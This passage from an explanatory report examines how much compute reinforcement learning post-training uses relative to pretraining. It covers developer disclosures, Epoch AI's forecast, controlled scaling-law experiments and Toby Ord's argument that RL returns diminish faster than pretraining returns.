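| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% for all post-training | Cost | DeepSeek's report | Medium |
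| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100% for all post-training | "Compute", no amounts | Cursor's announcement | Low to medium |

### What a share of 100% can mean

If RL and pretraining used equal GPU-hours, RL could have used between 14% and 133% as many FLOP as pretraining, based on Denain and Wu's ranges for chip utilization in each stage. So if xAI's chart showed GPU-hours, Grok 4's RL stage may have used far fewer FLOP than its pretraining. The same uncertainty applies to DeepSeek's 10% figure for V3.2, which measures cost. If a GPU-hour had the same price in both stages, 10% of the pretraining cost would correspond to between 1.4% and 13% of the pretraining FLOP.

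The share also depends on the size of the base model. Suppose one developer spends 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining and 10²⁴ on RL, and another spends 10²⁶ on pretraining and 10²⁵ on RL. The first is at parity, while the second's RL compute is only 10% of its pretraining compute, even though it used ten times as much RL compute as the first. Reaching parity takes much less RL compute with a small base model, so Cursor's claim is little evidence of whether its RL run was large by the standards of OpenAI or Google.

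A developer could raise its RL share without using more compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers agree to pause at set levels of pretraining loss. In 机器之心's account of the article, Kaplan warns that such limits would push developers towards smaller, cheaper base models with very heavy RL. They might even move some ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Either change would increase the reported RL share, the second just by relabelling the work.

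Even without any such incentive, the boundary is unclear. Epoch AI found it ambiguous what should count as "reasoning training", because fine-tuning on worked examples can teach a model much of its reasoning. For example, after a first round of RL for R1, DeepSeek had the partly trained model write many more solutions and kept about 600,000 training examples that passed its checks. It used them, along with about 200,000 examples of other kinds, for another round of fine-tuning. Generating those solutions is much the same computation as generating rollouts, but a developer could reasonably count it as data preparation. Cursor's figure and DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 avoid the question by covering all post-training, so RL's own share must be somewhat lower in both cases.

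IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that most large developers keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. The few published figures are unlikely to be typical. xAI and Cursor were launching products and presented heavy RL as a selling point. A company with an RL share of 15% would have had less reason to publicize it. If both companies' claims are accurate, parity is achievable, but the claims are poor evidence of what most leading developers were doing.

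### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would surge and then slow to the growth rate of training compute in general. It assumed that RL compute would keep growing tenfold every three to five months, as it had from o1 to o3. The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI thought RL could catch up with them "perhaps within a year".

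If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold in a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold in that time, so the ratio between the two shrinks by a factor of 250 a year. RL would catch up in about 10 months if it started a hundred times smaller, or about 15 months if it started a thousand times smaller.

The forecast doesn't depend heavily on the starting point because growth is so fast. Epoch AI's compute estimate for R1 was about six times the most that R1-Zero could have used, but starting from a sixth of the compute would delay the meeting point by only about four months.

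The pace of growth matters much more, and the evidence on it is mixed. DeepSeek's RL share rose perhaps threefold between R1-Zero and V3.2. If its RL compute had grown tenfold every four months, it would have risen more than 500-fold over that period. DeepSeek had less compute than OpenAI, so it may have been unable to keep up, but it is the only company in the table with published shares for more than one generation of models.

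The claims of parity don't settle the question either, because they only compare a model's RL compute with its own pretraining compute, while Epoch AI was comparing RL with the largest training runs in the industry. Composer 1.5 could have passed parity while using a hundredth of the compute of those runs.

Grok 4 is the model most likely to have met the forecast. Nesov estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Grok 4's pretraining used about as much compute and the chart showed FLOP, though neither is certain, its RL compute reached the scale of the largest runs two months after Epoch AI published, much earlier than expected.

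Epoch AI had a stronger case when it argued that RL compute couldn't keep growing at its early pace for many more orders of magnitude. If RL compute had started at R1-Zero's maximum of 10²³ FLOP and kept growing tenfold every four months, it would have passed 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2026. At Anthropic, at least, most models used far less than that.

### Most Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP

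On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. IT之家 reports that these included some models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some models had used considerably less. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, McCandlish later clarified that the figure included RL. This clarification is second-hand, but without it the figure would put no limit on the size of the RL stage.

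California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the 10²⁶ figure to help decide which models count as frontier models, and Anthropic had been calling since June for a threshold ten times lower. The figure is also roughly where Epoch AI put the largest training runs in May 2025. At fourfold growth a year, those runs would have been about nine times larger by December 2026. So for most Claude models, RL compute stayed well below the level at which Epoch AI expected its growth to slow.

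A model with just under 10²⁶ FLOP in total, split evenly between the two stages, would still have had about 500 times as much RL compute as R1-Zero's maximum. If an H100 runs at 10% of its top speed in RL and costs $2 an hour, half of that total, or about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take about 140 million GPU-hours and cost about $280 million. Amodei's prediction that companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on RL is therefore compatible with McCandlish's disclosure.

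Anthropic didn't publish the split between pretraining and RL, so RL compute for these models could be 5% or 100% of pretraining compute. The disclosure shows that a model can be among the best available without a very large training run, but this doesn't imply that little of the compute went to RL. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each of pretraining and RL would be at parity and still use less than half of 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

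In early 2025 Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model, and that future models would be much bigger. At $2 per GPU-hour, $30 million buys about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s running at 30% of top speed. By this crude conversion, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP would have used about six times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most of the 2026 models would have grown by less than that.

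But McCandlish's "most" leaves room for important exceptions. Nesov pointed out in a reply in backslashN's thread that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov thought Opus 5.5 probably had too. The models below that threshold would then be smaller or older ones, probably including Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. Nesov considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5, but only as a supposition.

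This limitation is serious because the models that may be missing from the disclosure are the ones most likely to have had Anthropic's largest RL stages. Those models could have followed Epoch AI's forecast fairly closely while Anthropic's other models fell behind it.

Even so, Nesov lowered some estimates after the disclosure. An earlier post had put the typical large model of 2026 at about 10²⁷ FLOP. For the Opus 4 series, Nesov had assumed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 8-bit precision, which would take about 50,000 H100s. The revised guess is about half as many chips, probably at 16-bit precision. If one of the more careful outside analysts was off by this much on pretraining, outside estimates of RL compute deserve even less confidence, since they also depend on the number of rollouts and chip utilization.

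Nesov also raises the possibility that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 partly on the output of a larger pretrained model. This technique, called distillation, complicates the count in the same way as Nvidia's use of R1, because a developer could report a modest total for the smaller model and leave out the compute used to train the larger one.

Kaplan attributes the low totals mainly to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress is now the main source of improvement, and that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because Anthropic needs huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

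## How scores rise with RL compute in controlled experiments

Leading developers rarely publish how much their models gain from extra RL compute, so the best public evidence comes from smaller experiments. In these, researchers fix the model, tasks and training recipe and track the score as compute increases. In the largest, scores followed a smooth S-shaped curve and levelled off well short of 100%. The height of the plateau depended on the recipe, and the same limit may not apply to a developer that keeps adding tasks and enlarging its models instead of training on the same problems repeatedly.

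### A curve that predicted the second half

Khatri and colleagues wanted to forecast the result of a long RL run from a short one. Pretraining teams routinely make such forecasts by fitting a curve to the results of small runs and extending it to larger ones. RL had no accepted method for this, so anyone choosing between two recipes had to run both for a long time or guess. The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, about a quarter of them on a single run.

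The team set aside 1,000 of its roughly 53,000 maths problems and trained on the others. After every 100 steps, the model attempted each of the 1,000 problems 16 times, and the team plotted the pass rate, the percentage of attempts that were correct. In the longest run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted a curve to the pass rates from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it, and the later pass rates fell close to it. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

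The curve has this formula, where C is the RL compute used so far:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R₀ is the score before RL training.
- A is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never quite reaches.
- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B is an exponent that sets how steeply the score climbs around the midpoint.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, the midpoint is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. After 1,000 GPU-hours the model has made half of the possible 40-point gain and scores 40%. After 10,000 it has made 91% of the gain and scores 56.4%, and after 100,000 it has made 99% and scores 59.6%. The first tenfold increase beyond the midpoint adds about 16 points and the next adds about 3. A higher B makes the middle of the curve steeper, so gains level off sooner.

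| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Share of possible gain, B = 1 | Share of possible gain, B = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | 2% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times | 67% | 76% |
| 5 times | 83% | 94% |
| 10 times | 91% | 98% |
| 100 times | 99% | 99.96% |

The longest run had a fitted ceiling of 64.5%, a B of 1.7 and a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours. The curve had covered 93% of the distance to its ceiling by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so doubling the compute should have added at most about 3 percentage points. The successful forecast is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because a guess that the score would barely move would also have come close. The Scout forecast was slightly harder, since about 8% of the gain on its curve still remained.

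The forecasts do show that training stayed stable, which does not always happen. The team's run of a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more rollouts hit the length limit. At the standard batch size, once 10% to 15% of rollouts were cut off, performance typically fell and did not recover. The formula has no term for such a collapse, so it can forecast only runs that stay stable.

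Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law instead. Its equivalent for a pass rate would be:

pass rate = A − D / C^B

where D is a constant. Khatri and colleagues tried this on the same run. Fitted to the points between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law put the ceiling at 100%. Fitted from 5,000 GPU-hours onwards, it put the ceiling at 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times. The two formulas agree once compute is far beyond the midpoint, where each tenfold increase divides the remaining gap by the same number (about 50 if B is 1.7). They differ early in the run, and a forecaster trying to save compute has only the early part to work with.

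### What raised the ceiling and what only changed the speed

A change to the recipe can raise the ceiling, or it can bring the model to much the same ceiling with less compute. Three runs that differed only by chance had ceilings within 1.5 points of their average, so the team treated differences of up to 2 points as noise. These are some of the fitted values:

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint, GPU-hours | B |
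|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Longer reasoning, up to about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Larger batches and longer reasoning raised the ceiling by 3.5 points but more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the midpoint. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe has made 79% of its possible gain and the large-batch version 21%. A developer who compared them at that point would pick the standard recipe, though it is worse for a long run. The larger model had a higher ceiling and reached its midpoint with less compute. It passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute.

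Two less obvious choices also moved the ceiling. One was the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model. Because rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model, the formula compares how likely each token is under the current model with how likely it was when it was generated. DAPO, a widely used loss function, stops the model from learning from a token once this ratio passes a set limit. CISPO caps the token's weight but still lets the model learn from it. Switching from DAPO to either CISPO or GSPO, which calculates the ratio for a whole rollout, raised the ceiling by a large margin. Changing DAPO's limit also moved the ceiling.

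The other was numerical precision. Generators and trainers run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token even when their weights match. These differences distort the ratio. When the team used 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer in both the generator and the trainer, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%.

Other choices, such as how to average over rollouts and whether to penalise long answers, mostly affected speed. Varying the number of rollouts per problem between 8 and 32, with the batch size fixed, made little difference to either speed or ceiling.

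A second set of experiments complicates this division. The team started with the finished recipe, undid one choice at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were within the 2-point margin. Returning to DAPO mainly slowed learning, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. Returning to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it hurt Scout. The extra precision therefore added nine points to a recipe with other weaknesses but almost nothing to the finished one. Many of the early comparisons also lasted only about 4,000 GPU-hours, so some of their ceilings are extrapolations.

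The survey *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists loss functions and precision among the factors that mainly affect speed, and data, grader quality and permitted length among those that can change the ceiling. This fits the second set of experiments better than the first. Either way, each ceiling is specific to one model, one set of tasks and one recipe, rather than a property of RL in general.

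### Why a plateau may not be the end

If a developer using the lower-precision recipe has reached a score of 51%, ten times more compute would add at most one point, because the recipe's ceiling is 52%. It would make sense to stop there. Fixing the precision would raise the ceiling to 61%, making more compute worth buying again at the same price until the score neared the new ceiling.

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 RL steps with 16 rollouts per problem. More steps with 16 rollouts made the model worse, but with 512 rollouts per problem its maths scores began to rise again.

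One reason is that small groups of rollouts often miss rare correct answers. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has an 85% chance of containing no correct answer, in which case the model learns nothing from it. With 512 rollouts, that chance falls to 0.6%. Liu and colleagues also point to another problem with small groups. Each update shifts probability among all possible tokens, so correct tokens that no rollout tried can become less likely. In their simulation, larger groups reduced these losses and very large ones eliminated them.

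Liu and colleagues report that using 32 times as many rollouts per problem gave better results for the same training time. The larger groups wasted fewer problems and kept the chips busier, which nearly doubled the rate of generation. However, they tested only one small model, and later work found a limit to the gains from adding rollouts.

Some plateaus come from the training schedule. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model's accuracy levelled off because the schedule steadily reduced the size of each update. Accuracy rose again when the researchers restarted from the plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps with a constant update size. Much of the gain came from putting answers in the required format, and reasoning improved only modestly.

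### A straight line or an S-curve

Most RL runs are too short to show where the curve levels off. For these, several groups use a simpler formula, the log-linear law:

pass rate = R₀ + b × ln(C / C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. Every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, so the formula can't hold forever, because it would eventually predict a pass rate above 100%.

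In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both laws on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained one version on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Each step used 512 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. They fitted the laws to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, by which point total GPU-hours had nearly doubled.

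On the 2024 AIME, the maths-only version rose from 14% to 33% in the first 200 steps. The fitted line adds about 3.9 points per doubling, while the S-curve has a ceiling of 36%. Extending both fits beyond step 200 gives these forecasts:

| Compute, relative to step 200 | Log-linear law | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% |
| 2 times | 37% | 35% |
| 10 times | 46% | 36% |
| 100 times | 59% | 36% |

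The two laws make almost the same predictions over the range of the data, and doubling the compute is barely enough to tell them apart. But a hundredfold increase in compute would be well worth considering under one law and a waste under the other.

The longer runs gave mixed evidence on which curve fits better. The maths-only version stayed closer to the straight line, but the version with coding problems levelled off and followed the S-curve more closely on several benchmarks and on average. Forecasts for maths and average scores were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit the curves, while those for coding and planning were less reliable. This was a harder test than Khatri and colleagues' because it used separate benchmarks instead of held-out problems from the training set.

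The fitted ceilings are especially uncertain. For the version with coding problems, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with the same training measured in steps. For the maths-only version, the fit put the LiveCodeBench ceiling at 100% and the midpoint at more than a million GPU-hours, because the curve hadn't bent enough to show where it would level off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses a log-linear fit because most of its runs covered only the early part of the curve.

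Cheng, Huang and colleagues also offer a theory of why both shapes appear. They treat each answer as a choice of strategy followed by an attempt to carry it out, and assume that from some point on RL changes only the choice. When the model rarely picks a strategy that works, few rollouts succeed and progress is slow. Progress speeds up as successes become common, then slows again when nearly every rollout uses a working strategy. Over a short enough stretch, a straight line and an S-curve both closely fit the resulting curve.

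Some evidence supports the premise. Across 240 questions, with 16 answers to each, the trained model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24 before RL. But the mathematical result assumes that there is a single training problem and that the model gets no better at carrying out strategies. It explains why both laws fit a short run, but can't be used to predict which one a long run will follow.

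### Power laws across model sizes and in games

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found yet another shape. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems and tracked the failure rate, which is 100% minus the pass rate. It followed a power law:

failure rate = constant × C^(−k)

If k were 0.1, for example, ten times the compute would cut a failure rate of 50% to 40%, and another tenfold increase would cut it to 32%. Larger models had a higher k, so they learned more from the same proportional increase in compute, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. With small amounts of compute, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one because it could run more training steps with the same compute. Values of k from the smaller models were good predictors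 for the largest.

This law sets no limit on scores short of zero failures, which seems to contradict Khatri and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that the runs ended while scores were still climbing quickly, as most short runs do. Training also raised scores on other maths tests but hardly changed them on coding and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) extrapolated much further, but not with language models. They trained small neural networks from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot (a space shooter) and Craftax (a survival game). Both games generate their levels by program, so an agent doesn't have to replay a fixed set.

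The best model size grew roughly with the 0.44 power of compute in both games, so with ten times the compute, the best model was about 2.7 times as large. The best batch size grew with the 0.39 power of compute in Starpilot and the 0.26 power in Craftax. These rules let the team use small runs to choose settings for a large one.

The team measured performance with Elo ratings, as in chess. Two agents played the same set of levels, and whichever scored higher on a level won it. Elo rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute, enough for the agent with more compute to win about four levels in five. The team fitted this trend to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. At ten times the largest fitted budget, its predictions were off by about 40 Elo points, too high in one game and too low in the other. At a hundred times that budget, they were about 80 points too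 high in both.

Zheng and colleagues tested their law over a far wider range than anyone has with language models, and it held up fairly well, partly because Elo has no upper limit. The games' own scores were much harder to extrapolate. But Elo only ranks the agents in the tournament, so it can't show whether an improvement is worth paying for. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of the upper bound for R1-Zero's RL training.

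At one compute budget in Craftax, a smaller network beat a larger one, even though the larger one had been ahead when both had less compute. The agents had learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward, but had stopped fighting enemies. Because they were replacing one skill with another instead of adding to their skills, the extra capacity was of little use. Zheng and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that one scaling law will fit every RL task.

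### Dividing the compute

These curves depend on how the researchers spent the compute. Cheng and colleagues found in the *IsoCompute Playbook* that the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget before levelling off. It rose because scores climb more slowly with more rollouts per problem but keep improving for longer.

The team tested this on about 6,000 easy problems, which the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, and 5,000 hard ones, which it solved at most 6% of the time. The best number of rollouts per problem levelled off sooner on the hard set. With large groups of rollouts, much of the compute went to problems the model never solved. Smaller groups allowed more training steps, in which the model could improve on the problems it sometimes solved.

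On easy problems, the extra rollouts mainly made the model more consistent, while on hard ones they mainly helped it solve problems it had previously failed. On the easy set, changing the number of problems per step moved the score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for changing the number of rollouts. On the hard set, the two effects were similar, at 2.2% and 3.1%.

A developer following this advice would start with enough problems per step to keep training stable, choose the number of rollouts to suit the compute budget, and use the remaining compute for more steps. The right number of rollouts varies with the model and the tasks, so the developer has to find it through trial runs. A poor choice can make RL appear to have stopped improving scores when a different allocation of the same compute would still improve them.

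### The same problems, many times over

In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more compute meant more passes through the same problems. If the 100,000-hour run used 16 rollouts per problem throughout, it drew 128 problems per step for 7,400 steps. That is about 950,000 draws from a pool of roughly 52,000 problems, or an average of 18 passes. The hardest problems came up more often because ScaleRL drops those the model reliably solves.

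Repeating training problems does little harm up to a point. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant and varied how often each problem appeared. Up to 25 repetitions made no significant difference, but at 100 the model was clearly overfitting, meaning it improved on the training problems at the expense of new ones. The *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments showed a similar limit. With a set of only 500 problems, increasing the rollouts per problem from 256 to 512 lowered the score on new problems.

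Even when repeating training tasks does no harm, it helps less than adding variety. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to expand agent training: adding environments (the tools and rules an agent works with), adding tasks, and adding rollouts on existing tasks. The study measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fitted a power law to each method. For an 8-billion-parameter model working on maths and code, the exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts.

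These exponents apply to the part of the loss that training can remove. Doubling the number of environments cuts that part by about 25%, doubling the tasks by 16% and doubling the rollouts by 7%. The order of these effects was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject that the team tried. Two runs with the same number of tokens and FLOP differed by 14 percentage points in success rate only because they divided the data differently. Adding tasks did almost nothing when there were too few environments.

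He and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, and they are confident in the order of the exponents but not their exact values. Of the three options, running more rollouts on a fixed set of tasks gave the smallest returns, and this is roughly what Khatri and colleagues measured. The ceiling they found therefore partly reflects the limits of what a model can learn from 52,000 maths problems. A developer that added new tasks along with more compute might see returns decline more slowly, but the tasks would add to its costs.

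### Why a pass rate is not a pretraining loss

Pretraining loss follows a power law over a very wide range of compute, while RL pass rates flatten. The two measures behave differently even when a model improves at a steady pace, so the flattening alone doesn't show that RL stops improving models sooner than pretraining does.

Suppose a model must get 20 steps right to solve a problem and has the same chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 90%, it solves the problem 12% of the time. Raising the chance to 99% increases the pass rate to 82%, and raising it to 99.9% increases the pass rate to 98%. Each improvement cuts the error rate per step tenfold, but the first adds 70 percentage points to the pass rate and the second adds only 16. The pass rate flattens because it can't exceed 100%, even though the model is still improving. On a harder problem with 1,000 steps, going from 99%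 to 99.9% per step would raise the pass rate from almost zero to 37%.

This doesn't explain all of the flattening. Khatri and colleagues' curves levelled off between 58% and 71%, so further training was bringing little improvement even though many failures remained. A fair comparison would measure both kinds of training on the same scale, such as improvement per dollar on the same set of tasks. None of these experiments does this, so the debate about returns at leading developers has to rely on other evidence.

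### How far the results carry to frontier runs

The largest of these language-model experiments, the 100,000-hour run, used at most 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is small by the standards of 2026. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in total, split evenly between pretraining and RL, would have about 3,600 times as much RL compute. Some of the extra compute would go to running a larger model, but the gap is still much larger than the range over which anyone has checked a forecast.

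| Experiment | Law | How far beyond the fitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | S-curve | 2 times the compute |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | S-curve | 2.8 times the compute |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Both | Nearly 2 times the compute |
| Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | Power law | From 32 to 72 billion parameters |
| Zheng and colleagues, video games | Log-linear Elo | 100 times the compute |

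A leading developer can use the method even if the published numbers don't apply to its models. It can fit curves to its own short runs, drop recipes with low ceilings and decide whether a longer run is worth the money. Its RL spending would then probably depend more on the recipe, because a team that predicts a plateau has good reason to look for a better recipe before buying more compute.

Outsiders can't use the published ceilings to predict where a leading developer's returns will run out, because changing the base model, the tasks or the permitted length of reasoning starts a new curve, and leading developers change all three between releases. The experiments do suggest that returns are likely to fall sharply for anyone who adds compute and changes nothing else.

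Among large developers, Meta has come closest to publishing a curve of scores against RL compute. As Cheng, Huang and colleagues note, Meta reported in its April 2026 announcement of the model Muse Spark that training scores rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Training scores can improve through practice on the same problems, so they are a weaker test than scores on new ones. The middle of an S-curve also looks like a straight line, so Meta's result is consistent with scores continuing to rise for a long time or levelling off just beyond the end of the graph.

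## Whether RL returns fall off faster than pretraining returns

The best-known argument that RL returns diminish faster comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), he argued that RL gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. He also found from OpenAI's charts that RL needed much larger increases in compute than longer reasoning did to produce the same gain. RL does provide little information for its compute, but this explains less about its returns than it seems to. The charts are better evidence, though the key ones cover one benchmark and very few models.

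### One bit per rollout

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, because the text shows the correct next token. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model might write 10,000 tokens, or a million as an agent on a long task, before it gets a single grade.

A pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is more likely than the other, the average is lower. For a success rate of p, the formula is:

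bits per rollout = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits per rollout |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |

When a model almost always fails at a task, another failure provides very little information. A success would provide much more, but successes are rare. If one rollout in a hundred succeeds, the average rollout provides about a twelfth as much information as on a problem the model solves half the time.

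A token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter in pretraining and 8 in RL. If each pretraining token gives the model one bit and each RL rollout gives it at most one, a bit from a 10,000-token rollout takes at least 13,000 times as much compute as a bit from pretraining text. For a million-token rollout, the ratio is at least 1.3 million. Ord puts the gap at more than ten thousandfold, which fits the rollout lengths common in 2025. The 5.3 million rollouts used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero could have supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte, while the text used to pretrain the underlying model contained 14.8 trillion tokens.

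But some bits are far more useful than others. Much of the information in a page of text is incidental, such as which of two synonyms the writer preferred, whereas the bit at the end of a rollout indicates whether a whole line of reasoning worked. RL on this scale raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's model about fivefold, when it should have made no noticeable difference if all bits were equally useful.

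RL also helps correct the model's own mistakes. A textbook contains few of the errors that a particular model tends to make, so pretraining does little to correct them. In RL, the current model generates the rollouts, so the grades apply to its actual behavior.

Graders can give partial credit too. If a model writes a program and the grader reports how many of 20 tests the program passed, there are 21 possible results, which carry up to 4.4 bits. That is an improvement, but a small one compared with a gap of ten thousand. Grading each step of the reasoning could provide much more information, if the developer had a reliable way to do it.

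A reader raised a more basic difficulty when Ord posted the essay on an online forum. If learning a bit of information through RL always takes 10,000 times as much compute as learning one from text, the model needs more compute to reach any given score, but the next tenfold increase still adds as many points as it would have without that handicap. For returns to fall off faster, the compute needed per bit would have to keep rising during training. Ord agreed that the information argument did not quite explain the pattern he had seen in the charts.

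### What OpenAI's charts imply

OpenAI's two graphs for o1, one of AIME accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute, use a logarithmic scale and cover about a hundredfold increase each. The original graphs had no numbers on the compute axis, but OpenAI later released a version with relative values. Ord read the following scores from them:

| | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
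|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 100 times | about 20% to 80% | 30 |
| RL | 100 times | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 |

Ord describes the RL line as almost exactly half as steep as the inference line, so going from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases in RL compute, compared with two in inference compute. His headline result is that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

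His own readings give a smaller number. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 60 points takes about 3.6 tenfold increases, or roughly 4,000 times the compute. This result is very sensitive to the readings; if the RL line had run from 30% to 70% instead, the multiple would have been 1,000. The charts therefore support a figure in the thousands, but nothing more exact.

OpenAI's launch chart for o3 provides a check over a longer range. Across o1's training and then o3's, accuracy on a version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,000 times the compute. This agrees well with the first chart, but the two are not independent because both come from OpenAI, use AIME and include o1.

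Ord also compared how many tokens successive models needed. If 10,000 times more RL compute raises scores as much as 100 times more inference compute, then 10 times more RL should raise them as much as about 3 times more inference. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 did match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. This is the most useful of his checks because the increase in RL compute is roughly known.

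The comparison with GPT-5 is weaker. On SWE-bench, which tests models on real software problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. Ord notes that this would fit if GPT-5 had received another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not disclosed the amount, so the result can't confirm the rule. Better training data or a better recipe could also reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

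The inference half of the comparison has broader support than the RL half. Ord found the same climb from 20% to 80% with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, and a similar slope for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. In other cases, more inference brought smaller gains or stopped helping before models reached 80%. For RL, he had only OpenAI's training curves. He argued that other leading developers' models were about as good as OpenAI's, so none of them could be getting much better returns. But a company with better returns might have used less compute or started later.

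### From inference to pretraining

None of these charts compares RL with pretraining, so Ord links the two using earlier estimates, one by Andy Jones from experiments with board games and one by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Both suggest that matching the benefit of 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference. Matching each tenfold increase in inference takes a 100-fold increase in RL compute, so matching that 1,000-fold increase, and therefore 100 times more pretraining, would take a million times more RL compute.

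Ord calls this "breathtakingly inefficient". xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and Ord calculates that for a gain the size of one early GPT generation, the company would have to replace each GPU with five data centres as big as the original, then use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

Ord presents the millionfold figure as an educated guess, and it should carry much less weight than the comparison between RL and inference because errors multiply at each step. The estimate falls from a million to about 300,000 under the 4,000-fold reading, or to 1,000 if an RL recipe has twice the slope. It is also unclear how well a relationship measured partly in board games applies to a language model writing out its reasoning.

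### Gains that depend on longer reasoning

Much of the gain from RL appears only when the model reasons for longer. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor, informally known as Claude 3.6 Sonnet, on which it was probably based. With the same number of tokens, the newer model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

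If RL adds 1% to the cost of training but the best results need 30 times as much reasoning, the developer's one-time cost rises slightly while the cost of each request rises sharply. Having more customers spreads out the training cost, but each new customer adds to the inference cost. Comparing training runs alone can therefore make RL look cheaper than it is.

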